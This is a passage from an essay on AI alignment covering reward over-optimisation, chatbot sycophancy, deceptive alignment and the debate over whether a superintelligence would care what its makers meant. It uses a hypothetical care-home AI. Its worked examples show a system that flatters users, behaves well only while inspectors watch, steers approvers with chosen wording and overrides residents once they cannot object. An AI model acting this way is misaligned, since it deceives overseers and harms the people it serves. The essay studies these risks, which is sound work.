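where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it began at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the damage came later and more slowly.

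Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then have kept rising.

Heavy tails are another possible explanation, but the scores looked mostly light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. They suspect the errors depend on how good an answer really is. Suppose a system judges very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes large errors about middling ones. Nearly all the highest estimates will then belong to middling plans it has overrated, and searching harder will not make the excellent ones rank highest.

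Later work suggests that the problem is not confined to one method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar pattern when researchers train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how far more data helps. Their theory says that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

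$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$, the square of Gao's $d$, is the amount of optimisation. More optimisation therefore stops helping once $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that, doubling the gain would mean multiplying $\log M$ by four, which takes a company from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues derive this by assuming that the system learns nothing from a comparison about any answers except the ones compared, again an extremely shallow way to learn. The reward models in their experiments could generalise to new questions, but the best achievable gain still grew about as slowly as the theory predicted, with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those reward models had at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the gold model had 70 billion. A superintelligence might learn much more from each comparison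 than these reward models did.

The gold model in these studies also counts as correct by definition, but real people can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from people fooled in the same way would only teach a system to fool them more reliably.

### Flattery in chatbots

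Something similar seems to have happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

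This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, but it fits the pattern of over-optimisation. A user may enjoy hearing that he is right to quit his job, and think differently a month later. Training that rewards only his first reaction will favour the answer he enjoys. The system that told Mr Pell he had indigestion made the same mistake.

Models still flattered users after the update was withdrawn. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used another language model to rate conversations with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, and found excessive agreement and flattery on average across all 30 tasks. It also compared models by release date and found no substantial trend towards more of either, but better general ability hasn't removed the fault.

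*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues of advice about personal relationships, in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report in a 2026 *Nature* paper, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

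OpenAI could reverse its update within days because the flattery was obvious. Users would find it harder to notice an error that made every answer slightly too agreeable, and a resident who felt better after each conversation might never suspect it.

### Systems that know they are uncertain

A capable system could learn that it tends to overrate the plans it ranks highest. In the first example above, it would halve every estimate. Its expectations would then be correct, but it would still choose the same plan because the ranking would not change. In the second example, knowing about the errors would improve its choice. An estimate of 11.5 is far too high to come from ordinary errors, so a system that knew large mistakes were possible would pass over that plan and choose one worth about 2.3.

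It could also ask. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from what people do. Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to consult people and to let them stop it. Suppose the system thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that moving Mrs Dunne would benefit her by 5 and a 20 per cent chance that it would harm her by 10. Moving her without asking is worth, on average,

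$$0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2.$$

If the system asks first, she answers truthfully, and it moves her only when she would benefit, the average rises to $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. The system should ask unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain of 2. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that systems should keep learning what people want as they act. Their theorem doesn't cover such systems, and they leave it to others to work out when continued learning would prevent a catastrophe.

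The calculation works only if the system has considered the right possibility. Suppose it allows that Mrs Dunne may find the new room too warm or too quiet, but gives no probability to her wanting to watch for her daughter's bus. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation $h$ after evidence $e$ is

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)},$$

so an explanation that starts at zero stays at zero. If she says that she misses the road, the system may conclude that the room is too quiet and play her recordings of traffic. As she says more, it will grow confident in whichever of its explanations fits least badly. Once it is confident enough, it will see no benefit in asking again or in letting her stop it.

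A superintelligence would consider far more explanations, and would surely think of the bus. It could also reserve some probability for wants it hasn't thought of, which would give it a reason to avoid drastic changes and prefer reversible ones. But it still wouldn't know which changes were safe, and if it reserved too much probability, it would never act. Observing people can't fully solve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result means the system needs some assumptions about what people want before it can learn from their behaviour. If those assumptions exclude the truth, more intelligence won't necessarily correct them.

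Questions also help only as far as people can answer them, and Mr Hale, who has never heard of visiting nurses, can't ask for one.

### Keeping the model of people shallow on purpose

Some researchers have considered the opposite remedy of building a system that knows as little about people as possible. *Behaviorist genie*, an Arbital article by Yudkowsky, describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and whose designers have prevented it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing what went on inside the mind. The system might understand materials and machines extremely well while knowing little more about people than where they stand and which buttons they press.

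Such a system would find it hard to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also be less likely to commit what Nick Bostrom calls mind crime, which could happen if a system simulated a suffering person in such detail that the simulation itself suffered. Yudkowsky adds that the restriction might make it harder for the system to improve itself.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) also argues that human checks on a system's work can be less reliable when the system has a model of the people checking it. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and experts check the design before anyone builds it. A design that looks good to the experts probably is good if the system knows nothing about them, but a system with a model of them may have found a design that merely looks good. For example, if ten designs in a hundred are good, and experts approve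 90 per cent of good designs and 10 per cent of bad ones, half of the designs they approve will be good. If the system can make bad designs as convincing as good ones, experts will approve 90 per cent of both, and only one approved design in ten will be good, which is the same proportion as before the check.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem entirely. If engineers keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system until one passes, they may select a system whose mistakes they can't see. But they would test far fewer versions than the system could search through.

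They also worry about programming mistakes. If one reversed the sign of a system's objective, a puzzle solver would solve puzzles badly, but a system with a detailed model of what people want might pursue the opposite of that. Someone could also exploit a system that cared about people by threatening to harm those people.

This protection has serious drawbacks. A system that can't model people can't work out what they mean by a vague request, so somebody has to specify every task exactly. Exact specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Even planning a transport network requires some account of where passengers want to go. Yudkowsky points out that the designers would also need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans partly affect, such as the laundry in a care home. Human supervision makes this harder still,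 because a system can learn about its supervisors from their corrections.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital article, Paul Christiano doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thinks that if a system became dangerous as soon as it started thinking about people, something would already be deeply wrong with it. That is a fair objection to relying on ignorance alone, but it doesn't refute the point about inspection, since even a system with no hostile aim can learn to produce whatever its inspectors approve.

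Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should model people either very well or not at all. A half-finished model may be the worst choice. The care home's system modelled Mrs Dunne too poorly to avoid its mistake about her room, but it could hide the mistake because it could predict her silence and the inspector's approval.

The theorems on capable agents are compatible with a system that knows little about people, as long as its tasks don't depend on them. An agent could be superhuman at proving theorems or designing alloys without needing to tell a contented resident from a resigned one. Keeping it ignorant would also require training that didn't teach it about people incidentally, which rules out the usual collection of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead.

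The theorems make a superintelligence with a shallow model of people much less plausible, because too many of the tasks it would have to master depend on how people respond. A behaviourist genie could be extraordinarily useful, but it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and somebody else could still build a superintelligence.

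## The argument that a superintelligence could not misunderstand its instructions

The plan to sedate the residents won because the system mistook quiet nights and calm notes for contentment. A superintelligence would hardly make that mistake. Any carer knows that the company didn't mean "keep the residents content" in that way, and a system that outperforms people at almost everything should know it too. Several writers have gone further and argued that a superintelligence could never cause a disaster by taking its instructions literally. In its simplest form the argument runs:

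1. A superintelligence understands the world.
2. Its understanding includes what its makers meant by their instructions.
3. A system that sees that an action is not what its makers meant will not take it.
4. Therefore a superintelligence will not cause a disaster by obeying its instructions literally, and stories in which it does are incoherent.

None of these writers puts the argument in quite this form, and they rest it on different premises.

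### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

The best-known example began as a warning by Gary Marcus, who wrote in a 2012 New Yorker article that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, imagined a superintelligence that rewired people to be happiest sitting in jars. Yudkowsky described a system whose designers trained it to recognise smiling faces, and which later filled the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that such a system would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

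Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that all these stories contradict themselves, because they make the machine brilliant at some subjects and hopeless at another for no reason. To conclude that happiness means a dopamine drip, the nanny has to ignore most of what people have written about happiness, including that they want a say in it. Yet the same nanny sees through every attempt to switch it off, which takes just as much subtlety. If it ignores overwhelming evidence in one case, it probably did so throughout its development, and it is hard to see how it ever became superintelligent. Loosemore isn't claiming that a stupid machine can't be dangerous, and he protested when critics read an earlier essay of his that way.

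Loosemore traces the problem to the assumption that once the system reaches a conclusion, no evidence can make it reconsider. He calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. If the programmers told it that the drip resulted from a design error, it would have every reason to believe them. It could not treat its reasoning as infallible while knowing that it wasn't. Loosemore expects a system built on this contradiction to notice it and redesign itself.

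Loosemore also thinks the stories depend on an outdated picture of AI, in which a program manipulates statements about the world and tries to satisfy a goal written in the same form. His alternative, "swarm relaxation", is a system of many simple elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its motives would also depend on many weak constraints, so a single badly worded goal could not make the whole system go wrong. He counts the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of this design, and counts no working examples of the first design at a human level.

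Today's language models are closer to his second design than to his first, and nobody builds them around a goal sentence. But the seven billion examples also count against him, because many people understand perfectly well what others want and ignore it without contradiction.

### Pinker and Mitchell

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls stories about a superintelligence misunderstanding its instructions "self-refuting". He argues that they require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't avoid elementary misunderstandings. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker intends, so engineers couldn't forget to include these abilities.

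In the same essay, however, Pinker argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to seek power, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". That undermines the third premise. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, a system could interpret its makers' intentions perfectly without having the goal of carrying them out. Pinker can avoid this problem by saying that sensible engineers would supply the right goals, but then safety would depend on the engineers and would not be guaranteed by the machine's intelligence.

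Stuart Russell challenged Steven Pinker on this in a debate that the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Pinker said that a machine pursuing a single goal regardless of side effects would be unintelligent, and that even cars have brakes as well as engines. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals together ranks possible futures, and the ranking will leave out things people care about. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among their values, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

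Russell added that a powerful optimiser tends to push whatever its goals omit to an extreme. Suppose the care home's system scores itself on sleep, weight and falls, and has forty hours of carers' time to allocate each day. If an hour of night checks always improves the score a little and an hour of conversation never does, the highest-scoring plan contains no conversation. This is true even if the system knows exactly how much the residents enjoy talking, because their enjoyment isn't part of the score.

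Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how machines form concepts, raises a different objection in her column for Quanta Magazine. She doubts that a machine could surpass people at every cognitive task and still lack common sense. She recalls learning to program on a computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". If she typed it after an error, the computer tried to guess what she had intended, and it was right surprisingly often. She also doubts that a machine could become superintelligent without goals of its own and only then be given goals by humans. In people, intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a culture, and she thinks an intelligent machine's goals would probably have to develop through its own upbringing.

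Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, who may be a poor guide to machines that learn in other ways. Even if she is right, the machine might not do what its makers meant. A system that developed its own goals might be less likely to fill the world with paper clips, but also less willing to take instructions from the company that runs the care home.

### Whether tests would catch a literal-minded system

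Kaj Sotala, who had written for MIRI, came to accept much of Loosemore's argument after long discussions with him. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) explains the argument by imagining how programmers might train an AI. They ask it to put a red block on a green one, then to turn off the lights, then to write a sonnet. When they ask whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, it answers that the line wouldn't scan. Each request depends more on context than the one before. An AI that ignored context so badly that it put people on drips would have failed long before the sonnet, perhaps by moving blocks when someone asked it to turn off the lights.

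Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a practical version of this point in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that nobody would give power to a literal-minded superintelligence, though they don't claim that one is impossible. If someone asked a robot to get paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a system without common sense would never be allowed to make the important ones.

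This is a good reason not to expect the care home to sedate everyone because of a simple misunderstanding, but a weaker reason to trust any system that passes the tests. Sotala once spoke to someone with strong psychopathic traits who had believed until a rather late age that people cried only to win sympathy. This person was still socially successful, and even charismatic. A machine might likewise do well in ordinary situations with a badly mistaken model of people, as KataGo did in Go.

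Tests may also miss a system that understands its makers but has other aims. The company might test a hundred candidate systems, of which sixty take instructions too literally, thirty do what the company means, and ten know what it means but pursue something else whenever they can get away with it. If the tests catch all sixty literal systems and none of the ten, forty systems remain. The proportion of unsuitable systems falls from 70 to 25 per cent, but all the unsuitable ones that remain know how to appear suitable.

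Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility deceptive alignment, and note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a system's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception and keeping humans in control of important decisions. Those measures may work, but this response no longer depends on the claim that a misguided system's lack of common sense would expose it.

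Russell is more pessimistic about testing. He says Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault that made some results wrong. To test a superintelligence properly, engineers would have to anticipate every way it might use the world to achieve its objective. Even so, he doesn't think it particularly likely that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, partly because he expects some early warnings.

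### What the makers meant

The first two premises are safe enough for cases as extreme as the drip. A superintelligence might have gaps in its knowledge, but it would surely know that people don't want to be forcibly drugged into contentment, because they have said so many times. The premises are less secure for wants that people seldom express. For example, a system that would never consider sedation might still fail to realise why Mrs Dunne liked the noisy room.

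Sometimes there is also no definite meaning to understand. When the company told the system to keep the residents content, it had not decided whether Mr Hale's peace of mind mattered more than his return home. Even a perfect interpreter would find only that nobody had thought about it. The system could ask the managers, or predict what they would say if asked, but their answer might depend on how it explained the choice.

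People can also mean exactly what they say and later regret it. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, compares people who command AI with kings, alchemists and generals "who mistook a map for terrain". In each case, someone with power specified a goal and was surprised by the results. AI mainly changes how quickly the goal is achieved and how few people have to agree to it first. A king's servants may have understood his orders perfectly. Understanding an instruction is therefore not enough to protect people from regretting it. A system would also have to foresee the regret and then warn them or refuse.

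### A system that knows and doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave the standard reply to the third premise in 2013, in answer to Loosemore's earlier essay. His summary was that the genie (the superintelligence) knows, but doesn't care. He imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that the machine can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that nobody built it to hate him, so the disaster can't have happened. He overlooks the possibility that the machine understood him but wasn't trying to do what he meant.

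In Zhu's terms, what the makers meant is a fact about the world, so learning it can improve a system's predictions, but it changes the system's reward only if the makers designed the reward to depend on what they meant.

Suppose the care home's system would score 95 if it sedated everyone and nobody intervened, 70 if it looked after them well, and 0 if the company caught it and switched it off. If $p$ is the chance that sedation would get it caught, sedation is the better choice for the system when

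$$95(1-p) > 70,$$

which means when $p$ is below about 26 per cent. A system that didn't know the company would object might sedate the residents on the first day of a trial. A system that understood the company would look after them well while inspectors were watching, and might change its behaviour when it expected them to stop. Its understanding would make it more dangerous, because it would pass the tests.

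Loosemore could say that this system still has overwhelming evidence of an error. It does, but the designers made the error by choosing a score that differed from what they wanted, and the system can recognize this without changing what it pursues. Similarly, a programmer who gets one sign wrong in a chess program may produce a program that is superb at losing. The program doesn't have to misclassify losses as wins, and its calculations contain no contradiction. Loosemore also complained that such a system's competence would be uneven, but it understands happiness as well as it understands off-switches, and uses both kinds of knowledge for the same purpose.

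In reply, Bensinger concedes part of Loosemore's case. A nanny that sincerely believed it was being kind by forcing people onto drips would be too confused to be a superintelligence. The story makes sense only if the nanny aimed at a quantity that its makers had labelled "happiness", and never at kindness. Many popular versions blur this difference by saying that the machine misunderstood.

Russell gives an existing example. Following the inventor Danny Hillis, he suggests thinking of the fossil fuel industry as a machine that maximises a badly chosen objective, something like profit. The people in it know what the rest of humanity wants, but their own preferences have little effect on what the industry does. The comparison is loose, since a company consists of people who can resign or change its policy, but it shows that a capable organisation can contain all the relevant knowledge about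 what people want and still pursue something else.

The makers could try to build the missing connection by instructing the system to check its plans with them. Yudkowsky once called a version of this an extremely good idea, but warned that a system designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a system that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them first. Loosemore is right if the system may do nothing without approval, because it would then need approval for the rewiring too. But if approval is another thing for it to maximise, rewiring is an efficient way to get it.

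Even a strict rule leaves some room for manipulation, because the system has to describe its plans to the people who approve them. It could gain approval by choosing its words, much as it steered Mr Hale towards talking about the garden. Loosemore would say that a system with a rich concept of consent would recognise this as cheating. It probably would, but that would stop it only if its makers had also managed to make it avoid cheating.

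Bensinger thought the order of events made this especially hard. A finished superintelligence could explain exactly how its makers should have designed it, but they would have to design it before they could ask. He assumed they would begin with a "seed", a much weaker program that improved itself. They would have to write the right goals into the seed when neither they nor it fully understood human values. If they got the goals slightly wrong, the superintelligence would later understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

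### What language models changed

Language models developed in a different order from the one Bensinger expected. By 2023, GPT-4 could discuss what people value in detail, although it was far from superintelligent. If asked whether a dopamine drip was a good way to make people happy, it would explain why not. Matthew Barnett argued that year, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that this removed a difficulty MIRI's writers had strongly emphasized.

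Barnett thinks MIRI's writers expected it to be very hard to produce a usable specification of human values, one that can judge outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. He also thinks GPT-4 came close to doing this. If so, they should have become more optimistic about one part of the problem. He separates this task from understanding human values and from caring about them. He denies that MIRI thought AI systems wouldn't understand human values, and he accepts that a system can understand them without caring about them.

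Yudkowsky, Bensinger and others answered that getting a system to understand human values had never been the difficulty. Yudkowsky said that getting those values into a system's preferences is different from getting them into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been concerned with the preferences. Some readers also replied to Barnett's actual claim, saying that a specification good enough for everyday questions may fail when a far more powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it.

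The older texts support parts of both accounts. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump isn't intelligent, so it can't misunderstand him. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes everything the wisher cares about, which would take something as complex as an entire human morality.

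In a note added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay was about the complexity of human values, and never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand them. That is a fair reading, since the story has no AI in it. But Barnett can also cite the story in his support, because the man's problem is that he cannot give the pump a good enough specification. If he had a language model to score each outcome from a full description, he could have ruled out the explosion without thinking of it in advance.

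The pump would still choose among an enormous number of possible futures, and it might find a few that the model overrated, as happened with harder searching in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Barnett's specification would have saved the mother from the explosion, but nobody knows whether it would be good enough for a device that searched as widely as the pump.

Yudkowsky's smiley-face example can also be read in two ways. He wrote that even a million training pictures might not teach a network to exclude molecular smiley faces. His worry here is that a learned specification might not match what people mean, though current models could easily make this particular distinction. But in his story the system keeps pursuing the faces after it becomes smarter than its programmers. By then it would presumably know what they had wanted, so the example also illustrates Bensinger's point.

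Bensinger's own essay is the clearest evidence. He wrote in 2013 that a superintelligence should understand a person's wish better than the person did, so he didn't expect it to lack understanding. But he also wrote that programming an AI to understand "Be Friendly!" seemed at least as hard as programming it to be friendly. And he thought it would be hard to set up training that rewarded a machine for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas, but easy to reward one for becoming smarter. Those last two remarks concern systems that are not yet superintelligent. Language models have made the first look too pessimistic, and the second too, at least if "correct" means the answers that thoughtful people would give.

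Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that they never predicted a superintelligence that lacked understanding, and Barnett is right that they had stressed a difficulty which now looks smaller. His point also has practical value. Since 2022 Anthropic has used a method in which a language model judges answers against written principles, and those judgements help train the model. The developers no longer have to define every term in the principles, because the model has already learned roughly what the words mean. This is close to telling a machine in plain English to be good and letting it work out the details, an approach Bensinger had treated as a way of hiding the problem.

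The care home's company could use the same method. It could have a language model read each of the system's plans and mark down any plan that the residents would object to if they understood it. The language model would reject sedation, and if it had been given Mr Hale's remarks about his house, it might also reject changing the subject to the garden. Training the system on these marks would discourage it from choosing plans that the language model would reject. The system might come to care about what Mr Hale wants, or it might learn only which plans get good marks.

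## Whether knowing what people want leads to caring about it

A system that cares what Mr Hale wants and a system that only wants good marks will choose the same plans as long as someone competent marks them. Their choices differ once people lose the power to mark or to interfere, and a small calculation shows at what point this happens.

### One model of people and two goals

Suppose the care home needs money, and its system is choosing between two plans. Plan A turns the residents' lounge into bedrooms and brings in 100 units a year. The system predicts, correctly, that the residents will object with probability 0.9, and that if they object they will manage to stop the plan with probability $s$. Plan B rents out the car park at weekends, which brings in 80 units and bothers nobody. A system that values only the money expects plan A to bring in

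$$100(1-0.9s),$$

which is more than 80 when $s$ is below about 0.22. If the residents' families sit on the home's board, the system rents out the car park. If the families lose their seats, it takes the lounge. It still expects the same objections from the same people, who just can't do as much about them.

Now give those predictions to a system that also counts a loss of $w$ whenever a plan goes ahead over the residents' objections. For this system plan A is worth

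$$100(1-0.9s) - 0.9(1-s)w.$$

The table shows the value of plan A for three sizes of loss, and which plan each system would pick. Plan B is always worth 80.

| Chance that residents can stop plan A | Money only ($w=0$) | Slight concern ($w=10$) | Strong concern ($w=30$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, picks A | 91, picks A | 73, picks B |
| 0.1 | 91, picks A | 83, picks A | 67, picks B |
| 0.2 | 82, picks A | 75, picks B | 60, picks B |
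| 0.3 | 73, picks B | 67, picks B | 54, picks B |

The strongly concerned system leaves the lounge alone even when the residents are powerless. The slightly concerned one takes it once $s$ falls below about 0.14. When $s$ is 0.3 or more, all three systems rent out the car park, so an inspector who visited only homes with strong residents' groups could not tell the systems apart.

Better predictions would not make the money-only system more like the others. If it could predict with certainty whether the residents would object, it would take the lounge whenever it foresaw no objection. If it foresaw one, it would still take the lounge whenever $s$ was below 0.20, compared with 0.22 without that knowledge. The system might also find a way to announce the plan that cut the chance of an objection from 0.9 to 0.15. Plan A would then be worth 85 even if the residents could stop anything they objected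 to.

The same trick would work for the strongly concerned system, because its loss depends on objections. To care about what the residents wanted, it would have to give weight to their losing the lounge even after it had talked them out of complaining, as it talked Mr Hale out of mentioning his house.

### Beliefs, desires and the orthogonality thesis

The example assumes that a system's predictions and goals can vary independently. The classic argument for this is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that a desire or emotion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It can rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, such as fear of a burglar who is really a coat on a hook, or it can lead someone to choose means that won't work, such as drinking strong coffee to get to sleep. Hume accepted that someone could therefore prefer the end of the world to a scratched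 finger without any error of reason.

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if both lists have butter on them and the basket contains margarine, the shopper has to change what is in the basket, while the detective has to correct his list. A world model works like the detective's list, and making it longer or more accurate doesn't turn it into a shopping list.

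Nick Bostrom made a similar claim about AI in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a goal that took a vast amount of memory to store, and a highly intelligent system whose main goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. A passage that Hot Air reposted as *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) illustrates how wide the range of goals might be. Even an alien would probably have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury and offspring. An AI system need not care about any of them, because it didn't evolve.

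The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, but some people have drawn stronger conclusions from it. In a reply to Yudkowsky for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan calls "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry about AI, since no creature is automatically nice, humans included. He thinks the argument needs the stronger premise that AI systems have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He finds that premise plausible, but support for it has to come from evidence about how people build these systems, not from the thesis.

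### Whether moral understanding has to motivate

Some philosophers think Hume overlooked how really grasping that you ought to do something itself moves you to do it, at least a little. Bromwich (2013) states this position, called motivational internalism, as a necessary connection between sincerely judging that you morally ought to do something and being motivated to do it. If this is right, a system that fully understood why it should tell Mr Hale about the nurse could not be indifferent to telling him.

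The standard objection is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who makes moral judgements and remains utterly indifferent to them. David Brink used this character in 1986 to argue that moral judgement and motivation are separate. Internalists often answer that the amoralist doesn't really make moral judgements, and that when he says stealing is wrong, he only means that other people call it wrong. Brink replied that this doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough, because we can imagine someone who accepts that morality really forbids stealing and still asks why he should care.

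Bromwich notes that opponents of internalism also point to real people, such as psychopaths and people with depression. A depressed man may be sure that he ought to ring his sister but feel no motivation to do it. Many internalists therefore make a weaker claim, that moral judgement necessarily motivates someone only if they are thinking rationally and aren't depressed. This version is harder to apply to a machine, because we would first have to know whether the machine was rational in the required sense, and part of the test might be whether moral judgements motivated it.

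Much of this dispute makes no practical difference to the residents. Suppose the internalists are right, and a system with no motivation to tell Mr Hale the truth has failed to make a genuine moral judgement. It could still know exactly what he wants, that his children would call its behaviour cruel, and which arguments they would give. Internalism would protect him only if a system that lacked genuine moral judgement were also worse at predicting people or at planning. Bostrom similarly argued in his 2012 paper that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a system might be superb at choosing means to its ends and still lack whatever else full comprehension requires.

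The internalist's strongest argument is that a superintelligence has to master tasks such as ethics, law and friendship, and can't be superhuman at them without that comprehension. But a system can succeed at these tasks by saying and doing what a person of good judgement would, and it could do that by predicting such a person well enough.

### Evidence from psychopathy

In most people, understanding another person's distress is hard to separate from caring about it, perhaps because we work out what others feel partly by imagining it ourselves. People with psychopathy are the obvious group in which to look for exceptions. Clinicians usually assess psychopathy with a checklist of twenty traits, including callousness and lack of remorse.

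In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic clinic, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several when the harm was done at a distance, such as by flipping a switch, than when it meant pushing someone by hand. The groups' answers did not differ significantly.

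On four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person by hand to benefit others, the psychopathic group approved more often by 20 to 40 percentage points, and fourteen men are too few to show whether the difference was real or due to chance. The dilemmas also tested only what the men judged to be right. The claim that they didn't care rests instead on their records, checklist scores and a stress test in which their levels of the hormone cortisol did not rise.

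The men might also have known only which answers people expect. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues in which offenders sorted misdeeds into those that are morally wrong, such as hitting a waiter, and those that only break a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. The researchers told them that exactly half belonged in each group. Psychopathy as a whole did not predict worse sorting, although its emotional traits did. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in answers. *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that intelligent people can learn the pattern in how others use moral words. Language models are trained on human writing, which contains a great many such patterns.

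Drayton and colleagues (2018) studied whether people take in someone else's point of view without being asked, which is closer to the care home's problem. They used a well-known task in which a cartoon figure stands in a room and can see some or all of the dots on its walls. People do worse at reporting how many dots the figure sees when they themselves see a different number. They also do worse at reporting how many they see themselves when the figure sees a different number, as though they had registered its view without meaning to. Psychopathic prisoners performed like other prisoners when reporting the figure's view, but the figure's view didn't interfere when they reported their own. The less it interfered, the more assault charges a prisoner tended to have.

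On this reading, these prisoners could take another person's perspective when they had a reason to, but otherwise tended not to. That would be a deficit of understanding as well as of caring, though a selective one. A system could likewise work out what Mr Hale wanted only when one of its plans depended on it.

However, the task may not measure perspective-taking. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, replaced the figure with an arrow, which can't see anything, and 49 people recruited online showed interference just as strong. The arrow may draw attention to the dots it points at. Marshall and colleagues still think that perspective-taking explains the effect when there is a figure.

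Larger reviews reach different conclusions about whether psychopathic people understand others normally. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits were worse at working out what others think and feel. The impairment was about the same for thoughts as for feelings, which is evidence against the popular picture of a cold but expert mind-reader. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Larsen and colleagues that covered only people assessed with the checklist. Of 1,672 results in 66 studies, 89 per cent showed no significant link with empathy of any kind. The remaining 11 per cent is about twice what chance would produce at the usual significance threshold, so there may be a small effect, but the reviewers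 found little evidence that these people lack empathy and doubted that some of the tests were any good.

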